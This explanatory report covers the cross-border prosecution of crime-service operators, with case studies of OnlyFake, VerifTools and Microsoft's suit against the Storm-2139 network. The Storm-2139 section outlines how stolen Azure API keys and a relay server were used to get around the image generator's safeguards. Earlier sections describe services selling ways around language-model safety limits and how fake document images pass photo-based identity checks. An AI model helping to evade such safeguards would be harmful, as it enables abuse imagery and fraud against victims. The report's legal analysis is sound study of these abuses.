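# Prosecuting the operators of AI-powered crime services across borders

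## What a crime service is, and how a foreign operator can be brought to court

A crime service, which police and criminologists also call crime-as-a-service, is a business that sells other people the means to commit a crime, so that its customers need little skill. These businesses sell floods of traffic that knock websites offline, phones for secret messages, software-generated pictures of fake passports, or access to AI systems with their safety limits removed. The operator is the person who runs the business and controls its site, prices and payments. Because an operator can live in one country, rent computers in a second and sell to customers who harm people in a third, prosecuting one takes treaties and foreign courts as well as detective work.

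*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces crime services back to an older trade in hacking tools. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people wrote their own tools and used them to break into networks. Later, people began to sell such tools. The tools were hard to use, so people also began to sell help with setting them up, and sellers found it more profitable to bundle the tool and the help into a service. Since the 2000s the work has split into separate trades. One group breaks into systems, another rents out hijacked computers, and low-paid staff with almost no technical skill do much of the routine work.

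### One cheap attack, three countries

The simplest example is a booter (also called a stresser), a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited use, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a teenager in Canada wants to knock an opponent in Japan out of an online game, and finds a booter whose operator lives in Germany. The teenager pays, probably in cryptocurrency because PayPal shut down booters' accounts in 2017, and enters the opponent's internet address. The operator's system then sends small requests to badly configured machines around the world, with the opponent's address forged as the sender. Those machines send much larger replies to the opponent, overloading their home connection for five or ten minutes.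 The buyer needs no technical skill, the operator has never heard of the victim, and the victim sees only traffic from strangers' machines.

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes seven Latvian nationals who allegedly ran a service renting out telephone numbers from some 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold hundreds of SIM cards. The numbers were registered to people in more than 80 countries, and customers used them to open over 49 million online accounts, many of them for fraud. Austrian, Estonian, Latvian and Finnish authorities arrested the seven in October 2025. Europol's April 2026 account records no conviction.

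### Who knows what along the chain

A crime service that uses AI can involve four parties: the model developer who trained the model, the operator who runs the service, resellers who sell access to it, and the end user who buys access and uses it against a victim. Older services such as booters have no model developer.

Hardly anyone in the criminal underground trains an AI model. Drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts, Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly use or adapt mainstream products. They also cite 2023 research by Lin and colleagues, who examined 212 services that sold ways around the safety limits of language models and found that all of them relied on just eight underlying systems. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI has so far intensified the existing trade without transforming it, with the clearest gains in bot accounts, spam and romance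 scams. Their evidence covers ordinary cybercrime but not state hackers or serious organised crime, so it may miss the most capable users.

How much a model developer can know and control about the use of its model depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can see each account's requests and close the account, though it may not realise that one account is relaying requests from several hundred people. If the developer releases an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, it cannot see the requests or cut off users.

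An operator knows far more about a crime service than a reseller does. The operator can see the customer list, payments, orders and complaints about failed orders, and can quickly shut the service down. A reseller knows the customers but may not know how the service works, and can stop selling without stopping the service. The line between the two is blurry. Vu and colleagues found that some smaller booters pass their orders on to the systems of larger ones.

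The end user is usually the only one who knows who the victim is and why they were chosen, but controls only that one order. Many booter customers wrongly believe they are breaking no law. Police believe most of these customers are minors, and tend to warn them and pursue the operators instead. Many people who run booters started out as customers.

### What makes an operator guilty

The simplest charge is that the operator committed the crime in person. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), or Budapest Convention, requires its members to punish anyone who intentionally and seriously hinders a computer system without right. A booter's own machines start the flood of traffic, so its operator fits that description. A seller of fake identity documents may instead face a forgery charge, for creating false data so that others will treat it as genuine. The convention had 82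 member states in June 2026, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. The charge suits cases against crime services because prosecutors can prosecute the partners, support staff and resellers for a single joint plan without proving who launched which attack.

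Under aiding or abetting, the end user is the main offender and the operator is the helper. The helper must also intend the crime. In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe says that an internet provider whose cables carry malicious code is not liable without criminal intent and has no duty to monitor its traffic. By the same reasoning, a company that trains a general-purpose model does not become an accomplice merely because some customers misuse it. This is one reason criminal cases tend to be brought against operators.

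Supplying a tool for crime is a separate offence, which a prosecutor can charge even if no buyer used the tool. The drafters argued at length over which tools to cover, and settled on devices and programs designed or adapted *primarily* for an offence. The seller must also directly intend the criminal use. They rejected a ban limited to tools that serve only crime because a defendant could always point to some innocent use, making the ban nearly impossible to enforce. They also rejected a ban on every tool a criminal might use, because guilt would then have depended entirely on the seller's state of mind.

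This offence covers tools for breaking into, intercepting, damaging or hindering computer systems and data, but not tools for forgery and fraud, so it does not apply to someone who sells a passport generator. Member states may also opt out of most of it, though they must still outlaw the sale of passwords and access codes.

### Why knowledge is the hard part

It is legal to flood your own server with traffic to test it, or to hire someone to do so. Booter operators therefore present their sites as testing services, and prosecutors must show that they knew customers were attacking other people's servers. American courts have long had to decide how much knowledge is enough, and two Supreme Court cases show the range of answers.

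In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the evidence against defendants who had sold supplies to illegal still operators showed at most that they knew what their customers would do with the goods. It did not show that they knew of the conspiracy, let alone that they had joined it. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler that had sold a doctor morphine often, over a long period and in unusually large amounts. A jury could infer from that pattern that the company knew the doctor was reselling the morphine illegally and meant to cooperate with him.

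The main question is therefore what the seller did beyond knowing about the crimes. There is usually plenty of evidence against a booter's operators. Some have advertised on hacking forums and published running totals of their attacks, and police have made test purchases to check that a site would carry out an illegal order. An operator who never asks whether the buyer owns the target will struggle to claim to run a testing firm. Sellers of encrypted phones are harder to prosecute because many honest people want private messages, so the prosecution must rely on how the company chose and treated its customers.

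### Getting a foreign operator into a courtroom

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to apply its criminal law to someone's conduct. States usually claim it because the crime happened on their territory, the offender is their national, or the crime had effects in their country. In the example of the game, Germany has a territorial claim because the operator worked there, and also a nationality claim if the operator is German. Japan can base its claim on the effects. For computer attacks, the Budapest Convention treats effects as part of territorial jurisdiction, so the state where the attacked computer is located has jurisdiction even if the attacker was never there. Canada can prosecute the buyer. Where several states have a claim, the convention calls for them to consult, and they may agree to hold a single trial or divide the defendants among themselves.

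The United States claims a wider reach for its criminal laws than many governments recognise, and many of its treaties allow or require a country to refuse extradition when the two sides disagree about that reach (Doyle 2016, *An Abridged Sketch of Extradition To and From the United States*).

A prosecutor with an undisputed claim to jurisdiction can file charges but still needs evidence. The case against one booter operator, arrested in 2018, began with his account at Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, which investigators linked to his Google account. When records are held abroad, police normally have to request them from the other government through mutual legal assistance. This is slow, and server logs are kept only briefly. The convention therefore lets countries first make a quick request to freeze the data for at least 60 days, which gives them time to send the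 full request. Operators can still hinder investigators by renting servers through chains of sub-leases in several countries. Europol reports that investigators then get their evidence late, in part, or not at all.

In urgent cases, most US extradition treaties allow a provisional arrest before prosecutors submit a formal request. Prosecutors then have between 30 days and three months, depending on the treaty, to deliver the request with evidence and translations. If they miss the deadline, the suspect goes free, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Extradition And Related Matters*. When nobody knows where the suspect is, Interpol can circulate a Red Notice, a worldwide alert that many countries treat as grounds for arrest.

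Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for trial or punishment. Most treaties require double criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both states. The convention's test for legal assistance depends on the conduct, not the name of the offence, so a German "computer sabotage" can match an American "damage to a protected computer". Courts have sometimes been stricter in extradition cases. Doyle reports that some US treaty partners could find no equivalent for attempt, conspiracy or American racketeering laws, a problem that many newer treaties address. A prosecutor who expects to need extradition therefore has a reason to charge the attack itself as well as the conspiracy. The convention's extradition rules apply only to offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison in both countries.

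The court that hears an extradition request does not decide guilt. In the United States, a judge checks that a treaty is in force, that the right person is in custody, that the alleged conduct is a crime in both countries, and that there is probable cause. The Secretary of State then decides whether to hand the person over. When the United States requests extradition from another country, American prosecutors do not appear at the hearing, so the case depends on their written statement. Appeals can add long delays.

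Many states refuse to surrender their own nationals, which Doyle calls "probably the greatest single obstacle to extradition". A convention member that refuses for this reason must put the case to its own prosecutors, but only if the other state asks it to.

Under the rule of specialty, a court may try an extradited operator only for the offences for which the other state granted extradition. If prosecutors later find evidence of a second criminal business on the seized servers, they must ask that state for a waiver before trying the operator for it.

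### Other ways to act against an operator

The operator's home country can hold the trial, whether or not anyone has asked for extradition. Requesting such a trial can be slow and expensive for the country where the victims live, and some states prosecute only certain crimes committed abroad. A country where the operator lives as a foreigner may simply deport them.

Police can also take down a service by removing its domains, servers or accounts, whether or not they have arrested its operators. A takedown requires only a company within their jurisdiction. In the booter operations of 2022 and 2023, American firms such as Cloudflare and Namecheap suspended seized addresses and redirected visitors to a police notice, wherever the operators lived.

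A company harmed by a crime service can bring a civil suit, as Microsoft did against the network it calls Storm-2139, which resold stolen access to AI. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, and a judge can order the transfer of a domain early in the case. But a civil suit cannot lead to a prison sentence, and a defendant abroad may ignore the judgment.

### Three measures of success

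Convictions are easy to count but a poor guide to whether misuse fell. Vu and colleagues point out that in a market with many sellers, arresting one operator may mainly help the competitors. Three other measures track misuse more closely.

The first is capacity removed, which is how much of a service, or of its whole market, stops working when the authorities act. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, which took half of all working booters offline.

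Recovery time depends on whether one measures the services or the attacks. More than half of the booters seized in that operation returned under new addresses, with a median gap of one day, while the worldwide volume of attacks took up to about six weeks to recover.

The last measure is how operators and buyers change their behavior. The booters that returned drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before, and some operators left the business. Buyers may give up or move to another seller (displacement). This measure is the hardest of the three to observe, because a customer who has stopped buying is hard to tell from one who has moved to a more discreet seller. Europol suspects displacement in the dark-web drug trade. Police closed the long-running Archetyp Market in June 2025, and two other large markets shut down soon afterwards. BlackOps opened in July with about 42,000 listings and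 had nearly 64,000 by the end of November. However, the number of listings does not measure sales or how many of Archetyp's 600,000 users moved to BlackOps.

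## OnlyFake and other sellers of fake identity documents

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of fake passports, driver's licenses and other identity documents. Its operator, a Ukrainian named Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026. Most of what his customers paid for was ordinary form-filling software, but he advertised the site as bringing AI to document forgery, and journalists have mostly presented him as the man who did so.

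### From Photoshop to a web form

Nazarenko started out forging documents by hand in his grandfather's apartment in Ukraine. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes him working in Photoshop for more than 12 hours at a time and spending up to a week on a single good fake. To work faster, he made templates, image files of a document whose name, photo and numbers the user can replace. He then built a website that filled in the customer's details automatically. He added generative AI last, once it had become widely available.

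In *Chasing OnlyFake*, Indra (2025) traced the sales side of the business across more than 35 forums, working for Resistant AI, a company that detects forged documents. The seller opened his first accounts in 2020. By February 2021 he was advertising five "passport cloud" websites, which sold templates much as other shops did. Someone registered the domain onlyfake.org in February 2022, but at first little changed except the name. The bigger change was "Generator 3.0", online by April 2023, which let customers upload a spreadsheet of names and receive finished documents in batches.

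OnlyFake's customers picked a document from a menu, typed in a name and address, uploaded a photo and had the result in under a minute, according to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a post on a financial crime blog. Someone who buys a template, by contrast, has to edit it, and a wrong font or a mismatched number can expose the forgery. OnlyFake's list price was $15, payable in cryptocurrency. The menu covered driver's licenses from all fifty American states and passports from the United States and about 56 other countries, and a customer could order up to 1,000 documents in one package.

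Nazarenko offered money on Telegram for good scans of real identity documents, especially American ones, to use as raw material, according to *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the Cox interview.

### How a picture of a document passes an identity check

A bank clerk can check a passport by feeling the paper and tilting the hologram. When a customer opens an account online, the bank often has only a scan or phone photo for its know-your-customer (KYC) check. The document's physical security features appear in that image only as patterns of pixels, which a forger with a good scan of a genuine document can copy.

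Software can still test whether the details on the document agree. A passport has two lines of machine-readable text along the bottom, which include check digits calculated from the passport number, the date of birth and the expiry date. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets passport standards, publishes the formula. For a date, the formula multiplies the digits in turn by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adds the results and keeps the last digit of the total. For someone born on 27 July 1952, the date is 520727, the total is 35 + 6 + 0 + 49 + 6 + 7 = 103, and the check digit is 3.

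This test exposes forgers who change the date without updating the check digit, but a program can pass it by recalculating the digit every time. Indra found that the OnlyFake seller was advertising free generators for these lines, and for the barcodes on American licenses, as early as February 2021.

Some companies ask for a photograph of an identity document instead of a scan because they assume that anyone who can photograph the document physically has it. OnlyFake therefore offered pictures of its fakes lying on a table, a sofa or a carpet.

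Others also ask for a selfie, as Biometric Update's *Guilty plea in OnlyFake digital ID scheme* describes. A selfie can show that the applicant's face matches the one on the document, but not that the document is real. A customer who had uploaded his own portrait to OnlyFake would match his fake document, whatever name he had typed in.

A picture alone can't pass stronger identity checks. A phone can read the chip in a modern passport, which holds data that the issuing government has digitally signed, and some companies can ask the issuing authority whether a document number is real. Companies that rely only on an uploaded picture are vulnerable, and OnlyFake's first public test was against one of them.

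### The case against Nazarenko

The public learned of OnlyFake in February 2024 from 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*. 404 Media used the site to generate an image of a California driver's license that appeared to lie on a fluffy carpet. It then used a second fake, a British passport, to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The site's owner, who called himself John Wick, said he could produce hundreds of documents at once from an Excel table. Antipov reports that former OKX employees later said the exchange had tightened its checks after the test.

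Nazarenko expected an immediate arrest. He destroyed his laptop, deleted his personal email and bought a new phone, but the site kept selling. The same month, a group of United Nations experts wrote to OnlyFake. They said North Korean IT workers were using its passports and licenses to sign up with freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment systems and get jobs under false names. They asked for information, and he refused.

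Undercover FBI agents began buying that May, and by the end of June they had five fake documents: a New York state ID card, a New York driver's license, a U.S. passport, a U.S. passport card and a Social Security card. A customer service representative also gave one agent tips on getting the fakes past the checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Prosecutors included this conversation in the indictment, according to Frank on Fraud.

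The tips are evidence that the people running the site knew what customers wanted the fakes for. OnlyFake carried a disclaimer that customers could use its products only "as a joke for friends", but prosecutors said Nazarenko knew his fakes were going in bulk to people on forums that criminals use. The size of the orders also counted against him, as it had in the morphine case of 1943, because someone ordering 1,000 passports is unlikely to want them for a joke. His advertising would not have helped him either, since Indra found regular posts announcing which companies' identity checks the fakes had beaten, usually with a screenshot of the verified account as proof. Nazarenko has since admitted that he used to tell himself the buyer was responsible for what happened next.

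He was careless with his own identity. When he cashed out the cryptocurrency, Antipov reports, he used an exchange account in his real name.

Romanian authorities detained him and, in September 2025, extradited him to the United States. On 26 February 2026 he pleaded guilty before Judge Margaret Garnett in Manhattan to one count of conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, authentication features and information. The maximum sentence was 15 years. He also agreed to forfeit $1.2 million, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* describes as the proceeds of OnlyFake's activity. The indictment had seven counts, and the prosecution had the other six dismissed, according to *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), a report from the court file by the Russian state news agency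 РИА Новости.

Prosecutors billed the case as "among first ever charges" for digital fake identification documents, but there was at least one close precedent. In 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment in New Jersey of two men from Karachi, Mohsin Raza and Mujtaba Raza, over the sale of digital images of false documents associated with more than 200 countries and territories. That indictment also included a conspiracy count.

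In June 2026 Judge Garnett sentenced Nazarenko to time served, about twelve months. She called the year in jail sufficient punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Only nine or ten of those months came after his extradition, so the total must include time in Romanian custody.

Nazarenko had planned to fly home from New York through Vienna, but the authorities handed him to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which held him in Newark. His lawyers asked the court to let him go to Moldova or Romania instead of Ukraine, then withdrew the request, and the court accepted the withdrawal on 7 July. The United States deported him in August, after he had spent about two months in immigration detention. He says he returned to Ukraine and later went to Thailand, where he is building an app for finding events and meeting people.

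He therefore spent roughly 14 months in custody, out of a maximum sentence of 180 months. The forfeiture is nominally the heavier penalty, since it equals everything prosecutors say the business earned. The government may not collect all of it, because he now lives in Asia.

### How much of it was AI

Nazarenko advertised "neural networks" and an output of up to 20,000 documents a day. Indra found very little evidence of AI in the documents and concluded that the term served mainly as marketing. The site seemed to use generative AI only for portraits and signatures, which he calls the trickiest parts of a forgery. He explains that image generators struggled to produce the same details twice, while a template guarantees the identical layout that every passport needs.

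Indra's finding is easier to believe because his employer would gain more from a frightening story about AI than from a dull one about templates. Nazarenko's account broadly agrees with it. He says his team added neural networks later, to make faces and backgrounds look real. But Indra was describing the image generators of 2023 and 2024, and a newer service may not have the same limits.

The prosecutors' announcement of the plea does not mention AI. It describes a website where customers chose a document from a menu and paid for a picture of it. But eSecurity Planet's *Operator of AI Fake ID Platform Pleads Guilty* says prosecutors claimed that AI made the operation automatic and scalable, and РИА Новости also includes AI in its summary of the investigators' account. The allegations that Frank on Fraud takes from the indictment concern the test purchases, the customer service tips, the disclaimer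 and the criminal forums.

The charge did not depend on that claim, even if prosecutors did make it in court. Section 1028 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly and without lawful authority produces or transfers a false identification document. In 2000, Congress extended the law to templates and computer files, with people who sold forgery kits on the internet in mind. A forger commits the same offence whether he uses Photoshop or a neural network, so prosecutors don't have to prove which software he used.

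Customers could upload their own photos, so without a face generator OnlyFake would have been less convenient but could still have sold its main product. The company behind whichever image model Nazarenko used was therefore poorly placed to stop the business, since it could have done little about the templates, the check digits or the spreadsheet.

### The missing 70,000 documents

Prosecutors said that OnlyFake had generated at least 10,000 documents. At the list price of $15 each, 10,000 documents would have brought in $150,000. Nazarenko would have had to sell 80,000 at that price to earn the $1.2 million he agreed to forfeit, and bulk discounts would raise that number to 120,000 if the average price were $10. Prosecutors also described customer payments of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in the announcement, and even $200,000 would have taken more than 13,000 sales at the list price.

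The simplest explanation is that 10,000 is a minimum. Prosecutors wrote "at least approximately" in front of it, and a careful prosecutor claims only as many documents as the surviving records can prove. The higher number is not implausible. Spread over the four years from 2021 to 2024, 80,000 documents come to about 55 a day, which is a modest trade for a site that took orders by the thousand. (At the advertised rate of 20,000 a day, OnlyFake would have needed four days.)

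Nazarenko also had other products for sale. The business began with templates, and Indra found its seller offering a $150 forgery manual and a training course. Prosecutors tied the forfeiture to OnlyFake's activity in general, so it may include money from such products. These sales are unlikely to account for most of the gap, since filling it would take the sale of 7,000 manuals.

Rising cryptocurrency prices could also explain part of the gap between $150,000 and $1.2 million. Bitcoin that a customer paid in late 2022 was worth several times as much three years later, and prosecutors may have valued the coins at the later price. To explain the whole gap, the coins would have had to gain eightfold on average, and bitcoin did not rise that much between the sales and the plea.

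Finally, the two sides agreed on the forfeiture amount in a plea deal, and no witness had to defend it in front of a jury. An undercount of documents probably explains most of the difference, with the other factors contributing. If so, OnlyFake put more fakes into circulation than the 10,000 reported in most headlines about the case, perhaps eight times as many.

### Two larger sellers

OnlyFake was the most famous seller of fake documents, but not the biggest. American authorities have acted against two others and attributed more money to each. The table estimates how many documents each seller sold by dividing its reported receipts by its advertised price. These estimates are rough, and the one for VerifTools is probably too high because $9 was its lowest price.

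| Service | Price | Reported receipts | Documents at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlyFake | $15 for a finished image | $1.2 million | 80,000 |
| TechTreek | $12 for a U.S. passport template | $2.9 million (alleged) | about 242,000 |
| VerifTools | from $9 for a finished image | $6.4 million | up to 711,000 |

Prosecutors say TechTreek belonged to Zahid Hasan, a 29-year-old from Dhaka, Bangladesh. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver's Licenses* (2025) lists nine counts against him: six of transferring false identification documents, two of false use of a passport and one of Social Security fraud. The Social Security fraud count carries up to five years in prison, and each of the others up to 15. He allegedly ran TechTreek and a second shop, EGiftCardStoreBD, from at least 2021 until 2025. Besides the passport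 template, he sold a Montana driver's license for $14.05 and a Social Security card for $9.37.

Hasan's shops sold files for buyers to fill in, as Nazarenko did before he built his generator. Prosecutors do not mention AI in Hasan's case, and they charged him with the same kind of offence as Nazarenko, which carries the same 15-year maximum.

TechTreek allegedly took $2.9 million from just over 1,400 customers, or about $2,000 each, which would buy some 170 passport templates. That is odd, because templates are reusable and a person forging one kind of document needs only one. Perhaps many of the customers were resellers, or professionals who bought templates for dozens of countries. TechTreek may also have sold other goods, in which case it sold far fewer templates.

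The basis for prosecuting the case in Montana is a small transaction on 13 May 2025, when a person in Bozeman paid both shops in bitcoin and Hasan allegedly sent, or tried to send, the templates there. The FBI worked with the counterterrorism and transnational crime unit of the Dhaka police, and the United States seized three domains. Prosecutors reported no arrest when they unsealed the indictment in December 2025, and no court has convicted Hasan.

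The authorities have not named any operator of VerifTools. The site worked much like OnlyFake. A user uploaded a passport photo, entered false details and downloaded the finished document. Investigators linked its fakes to bank fraud, phishing, helpdesk scams and fraudulent benefit claims, according to Teiss' *FBI and Dutch police dismantle VerifTools marketplace for fake IDs*.

The FBI began investigating VerifTools, a marketplace for fake IDs, in August 2022, three years before the takedown, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*. On 28 August 2025 the department announced the seizure of two domains and a blog. Dutch police took two physical and 21 virtual servers from a data center in Amsterdam, SecurityWeek's *VerifTools Fake ID Operation Dismantled by Law Enforcement* reports. The American prosecutor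 in charge said that people who build or sell tools like VerifTools are part of the crime, according to Cyber Daily's *US and Dutch authorities seize fake ID marketplace VerifTools* (2025). CoinGeek reported at the time that police had arrested nobody.

### Which of the sites came back

VerifTools returned on 28 August, the day of the announcement, when its operators told customers on Telegram that they had relaunched the service at veriftools.com (The Hacker News, 2025). That domain had been registered in December 2018, so the operators could have had it in reserve for years. The booters that came back after the 2022 seizures did so about as quickly. If a takedown leaves the operators free, with their templates, their software and a way to reach their customers, they lose some hardware and a web address. The data on the Amsterdam servers may be the more lasting result, because it could help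 investigators identify operators and customers.

Prosecutors did not mention seizing OnlyFake's website when they announced the plea of its operator, Nazarenko. The blog Frank on Fraud found the site's Generator 3.0 page still online shortly afterwards. According to the blog, it was doubtful that anyone could fill an order with Nazarenko in jail, and the FBI might have left the page running to catch buyers.

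Another possibility is that someone else kept the business going. Nazarenko pleaded guilty to a conspiracy, but prosecutors named no partner in their announcement. Indra found that the account that advertised OnlyFake on the forums, which used a blue cat as its picture, was still posting in January 2025, months after the FBI's purchases. The account treated John Wick, the supposed technical mastermind, as a different person. Prosecutors list "John Wick" among Nazarenko's aliases, so he may have been behind both identities. But a customer service representative advised the undercover agent, which suggests a staff, and Antipov writes of a team.

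Even before Nazarenko's arrest, Indra found many template sellers with larger collections or more visitors than OnlyFake, and warned that any of them could copy its generator. Cox reports that imitators did appear and that the FBI has shut down some of OnlyFake's competitors. The authorities have not published figures on how many fake documents now reach banks and exchanges, so nobody can say whether removing Nazarenko reduced the supply or only moved his customers to other sellers.

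## Storm-2139: a company sues the resellers of stolen AI access

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a loose network of people who, the company alleges, stole and resold access to its AI image generator. Some of the buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the alleged members in a Virginia court, and two months later it named four of them. The four men have so far faced only Microsoft's lawsuit, whereas OnlyFake's operator faced the FBI and a federal judge in Manhattan. There is no public record of a court finding any of the four liable.

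### How the scheme allegedly worked

Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business. Its Azure OpenAI Service lets approved customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines. In 2024 those models included the image generator DALL·E. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of 52 letters and numbers that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name and at the customer's expense.

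Programmers sometimes accidentally publish their keys in code they share. Steven Masada, writing for Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, said that the group had collected credentials from public websites. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) was more cautious, stating that the company did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys.

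The defendants allegedly ran a relay server that forwarded buyers' requests to Microsoft with stolen keys, so the requests appeared to come from paying businesses. Some of the keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The relay saved the finished images on a rented Amazon server in Virginia. The group also evaded the safeguards that should have blocked such images.

Microsoft noticed the stolen access on a Friday afternoon in July 2024. The company says its security staff cancelled one stolen key, then saw more appear on an anonymous message board. It says buyers used the access to make thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual, violent or hateful.

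### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into three roles. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels. Users made the images. The providers were therefore the operators and resellers of this crime service. OpenAI, which developed the model, is not a party to the suit.

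| Alleged member | Apparent location | Alleged part | Position in the suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz") | Iran | Controlled the page and code store that supplied the buyers' software | Named |
| Ricky Yuen ("cg-dot") | Hong Kong | Kept a version of the relay built for Google's AI service | Named |
| Alan Krysiak ("Drago") | United Kingdom | Had a relay for Microsoft's and other companies' AI services, and stolen credentials | Named |
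| Phát Phùng Tấn ("Asakuri") | Vietnam | Had a similar relay and stolen credentials | Named |
| "Sekrit" | Austria | Linked to a website in the network | Accused, but not by name |
| Unnamed person | Illinois | Had access to the original relay software | Dropped, name withheld |

Microsoft also accuses seven unidentified users. Four allegedly made images that broke its rules. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into the service but do not seem to have made anything prohibited.

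The roles of developer and provider overlap. Microsoft calls the four named men the "primary developers" of the tools, but its diagram of the network shows only Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers. Whether someone wrote the software or sold access with it matters in court, because relays also have honest uses. Companies run them to cut the cost of AI queries, according to Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*. Anyone suing a relay's developer therefore needs evidence of what the developer built it for.

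### From ten John Does to four names

Microsoft filed its first complaint on 19 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. It sued ten "John Does", people whose names it did not know, and the court sealed the file so that they would not learn of the case. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the judge as Michael Nachmanoff.

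The court issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that a judge can make before hearing the other side. The order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. The company then redirected the site's traffic to its own servers for study, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* describes. Microsoft also won the right to demand records early in the case and to have evidence preserved on the computers that hosted the scheme. The court unsealed the file on 10 January 2025 and later replaced the emergency order with a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends.

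On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed the amended complaint with the four names and dropped its claims against the person in Illinois "without prejudice", meaning it can sue again. Its lawyers said they wanted to avoid entanglement with a possible criminal case. A civil defendant can demand to see the other side's evidence, and prosecutors don't want a suspect to see that evidence before an arrest.

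Microsoft withheld the name of a second person, in Florida, for the same reason. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* described the criminal investigations as pending, but Microsoft wrote only of "potential" ones. The suit therefore proceeded mainly against people abroad and left out the two suspects whom American police could most easily arrest.

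### The legal claims

Microsoft makes seven claims, and all of them concern harm to Microsoft or its customers.

The first is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Two more, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, are for getting past the technical locks on copyrighted software and for supplying tools "primarily designed" to do so. The "primarily designed" test is very close to the Budapest Convention's rule on criminal tools. The copyright law sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 violations under each of these two claims, so each claim could be worth between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

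The fourth claim concerns trademarks, the category under which Law360 lists the whole case. Microsoft gives images made with its AI a hidden label that records where they came from. The label helped investigators trace the images, but pictures Microsoft had banned were also circulating with its name inside them. Microsoft argues that this misleads people about who stands behind the images.

The fifth claim is closest to a prosecution. It is brought under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which was written with organised crime in mind. The act lets a private company sue a group that has harmed it through a pattern of crimes, and collect triple damages. Microsoft alleges wire fraud and the use of stolen access codes, and has to show only that the defendants more likely than not committed these crimes. The last two claims, under Virginia law, are for interfering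 with Microsoft's computers and with its customers' contracts.

None of the named men lives in Virginia, so Microsoft also had to explain why the case belonged there. It pointed to the Amazon server and to the group's web addresses, because the organisations that manage all .org and .net addresses are based in Reston, Virginia. The web-address argument is a weak basis for authority over a man in Iran, since it would apply to anyone in the world with a .org site. As a fallback, Microsoft relied on a federal rule that can give a court authority over a foreigner because of his dealings with the United States as a whole.

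### What a court can order when nobody appears

Defendants in such cases rarely appear in court, and American courts have a routine for this. A judge can first act without warning them, because an operator with a day's notice could move the site. JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021) reports that the same Virginia court let Microsoft disable a set of lookalike web addresses in 2021, and that Judge Rossie Alston Jr. found good cause to do so without prior notice.

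The plaintiff must then notify the defendants, and courts accept email or a public web page when no better address exists. In a notice published in another case in June 2026, Microsoft warned the unnamed defendants that the court may rule against them by default if they do not answer. In a default, the court treats the plaintiff's factual claims as admitted, except for the amount of damages. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York gave Microsoft a default judgment against defendants who had received notice by email and website but never appeared.

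Default judgments can be slow. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unnamed defendants more than a year after the company sued them.

Like a police takedown, such an order works through companies within reach. The court can tell a domain registrar to lock an operator out of a web address, as happened in a 2026 Microsoft case summarised in internetcases' *Computer Crime*. The operator may ignore the order. According to Microsoft's law firm, Cahill (2024), three defendants in Vietnam did so after an earlier suit by reopening their marketplace under a new address, and Microsoft had to go back to court and seize that one too.

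Collecting damages is harder than seizing web addresses. Krysiak apparently lives in England, where courts generally refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against someone who was never in the foreign country and took no part in the case. A 1980 British statute also bars them from enforcing triple damages.

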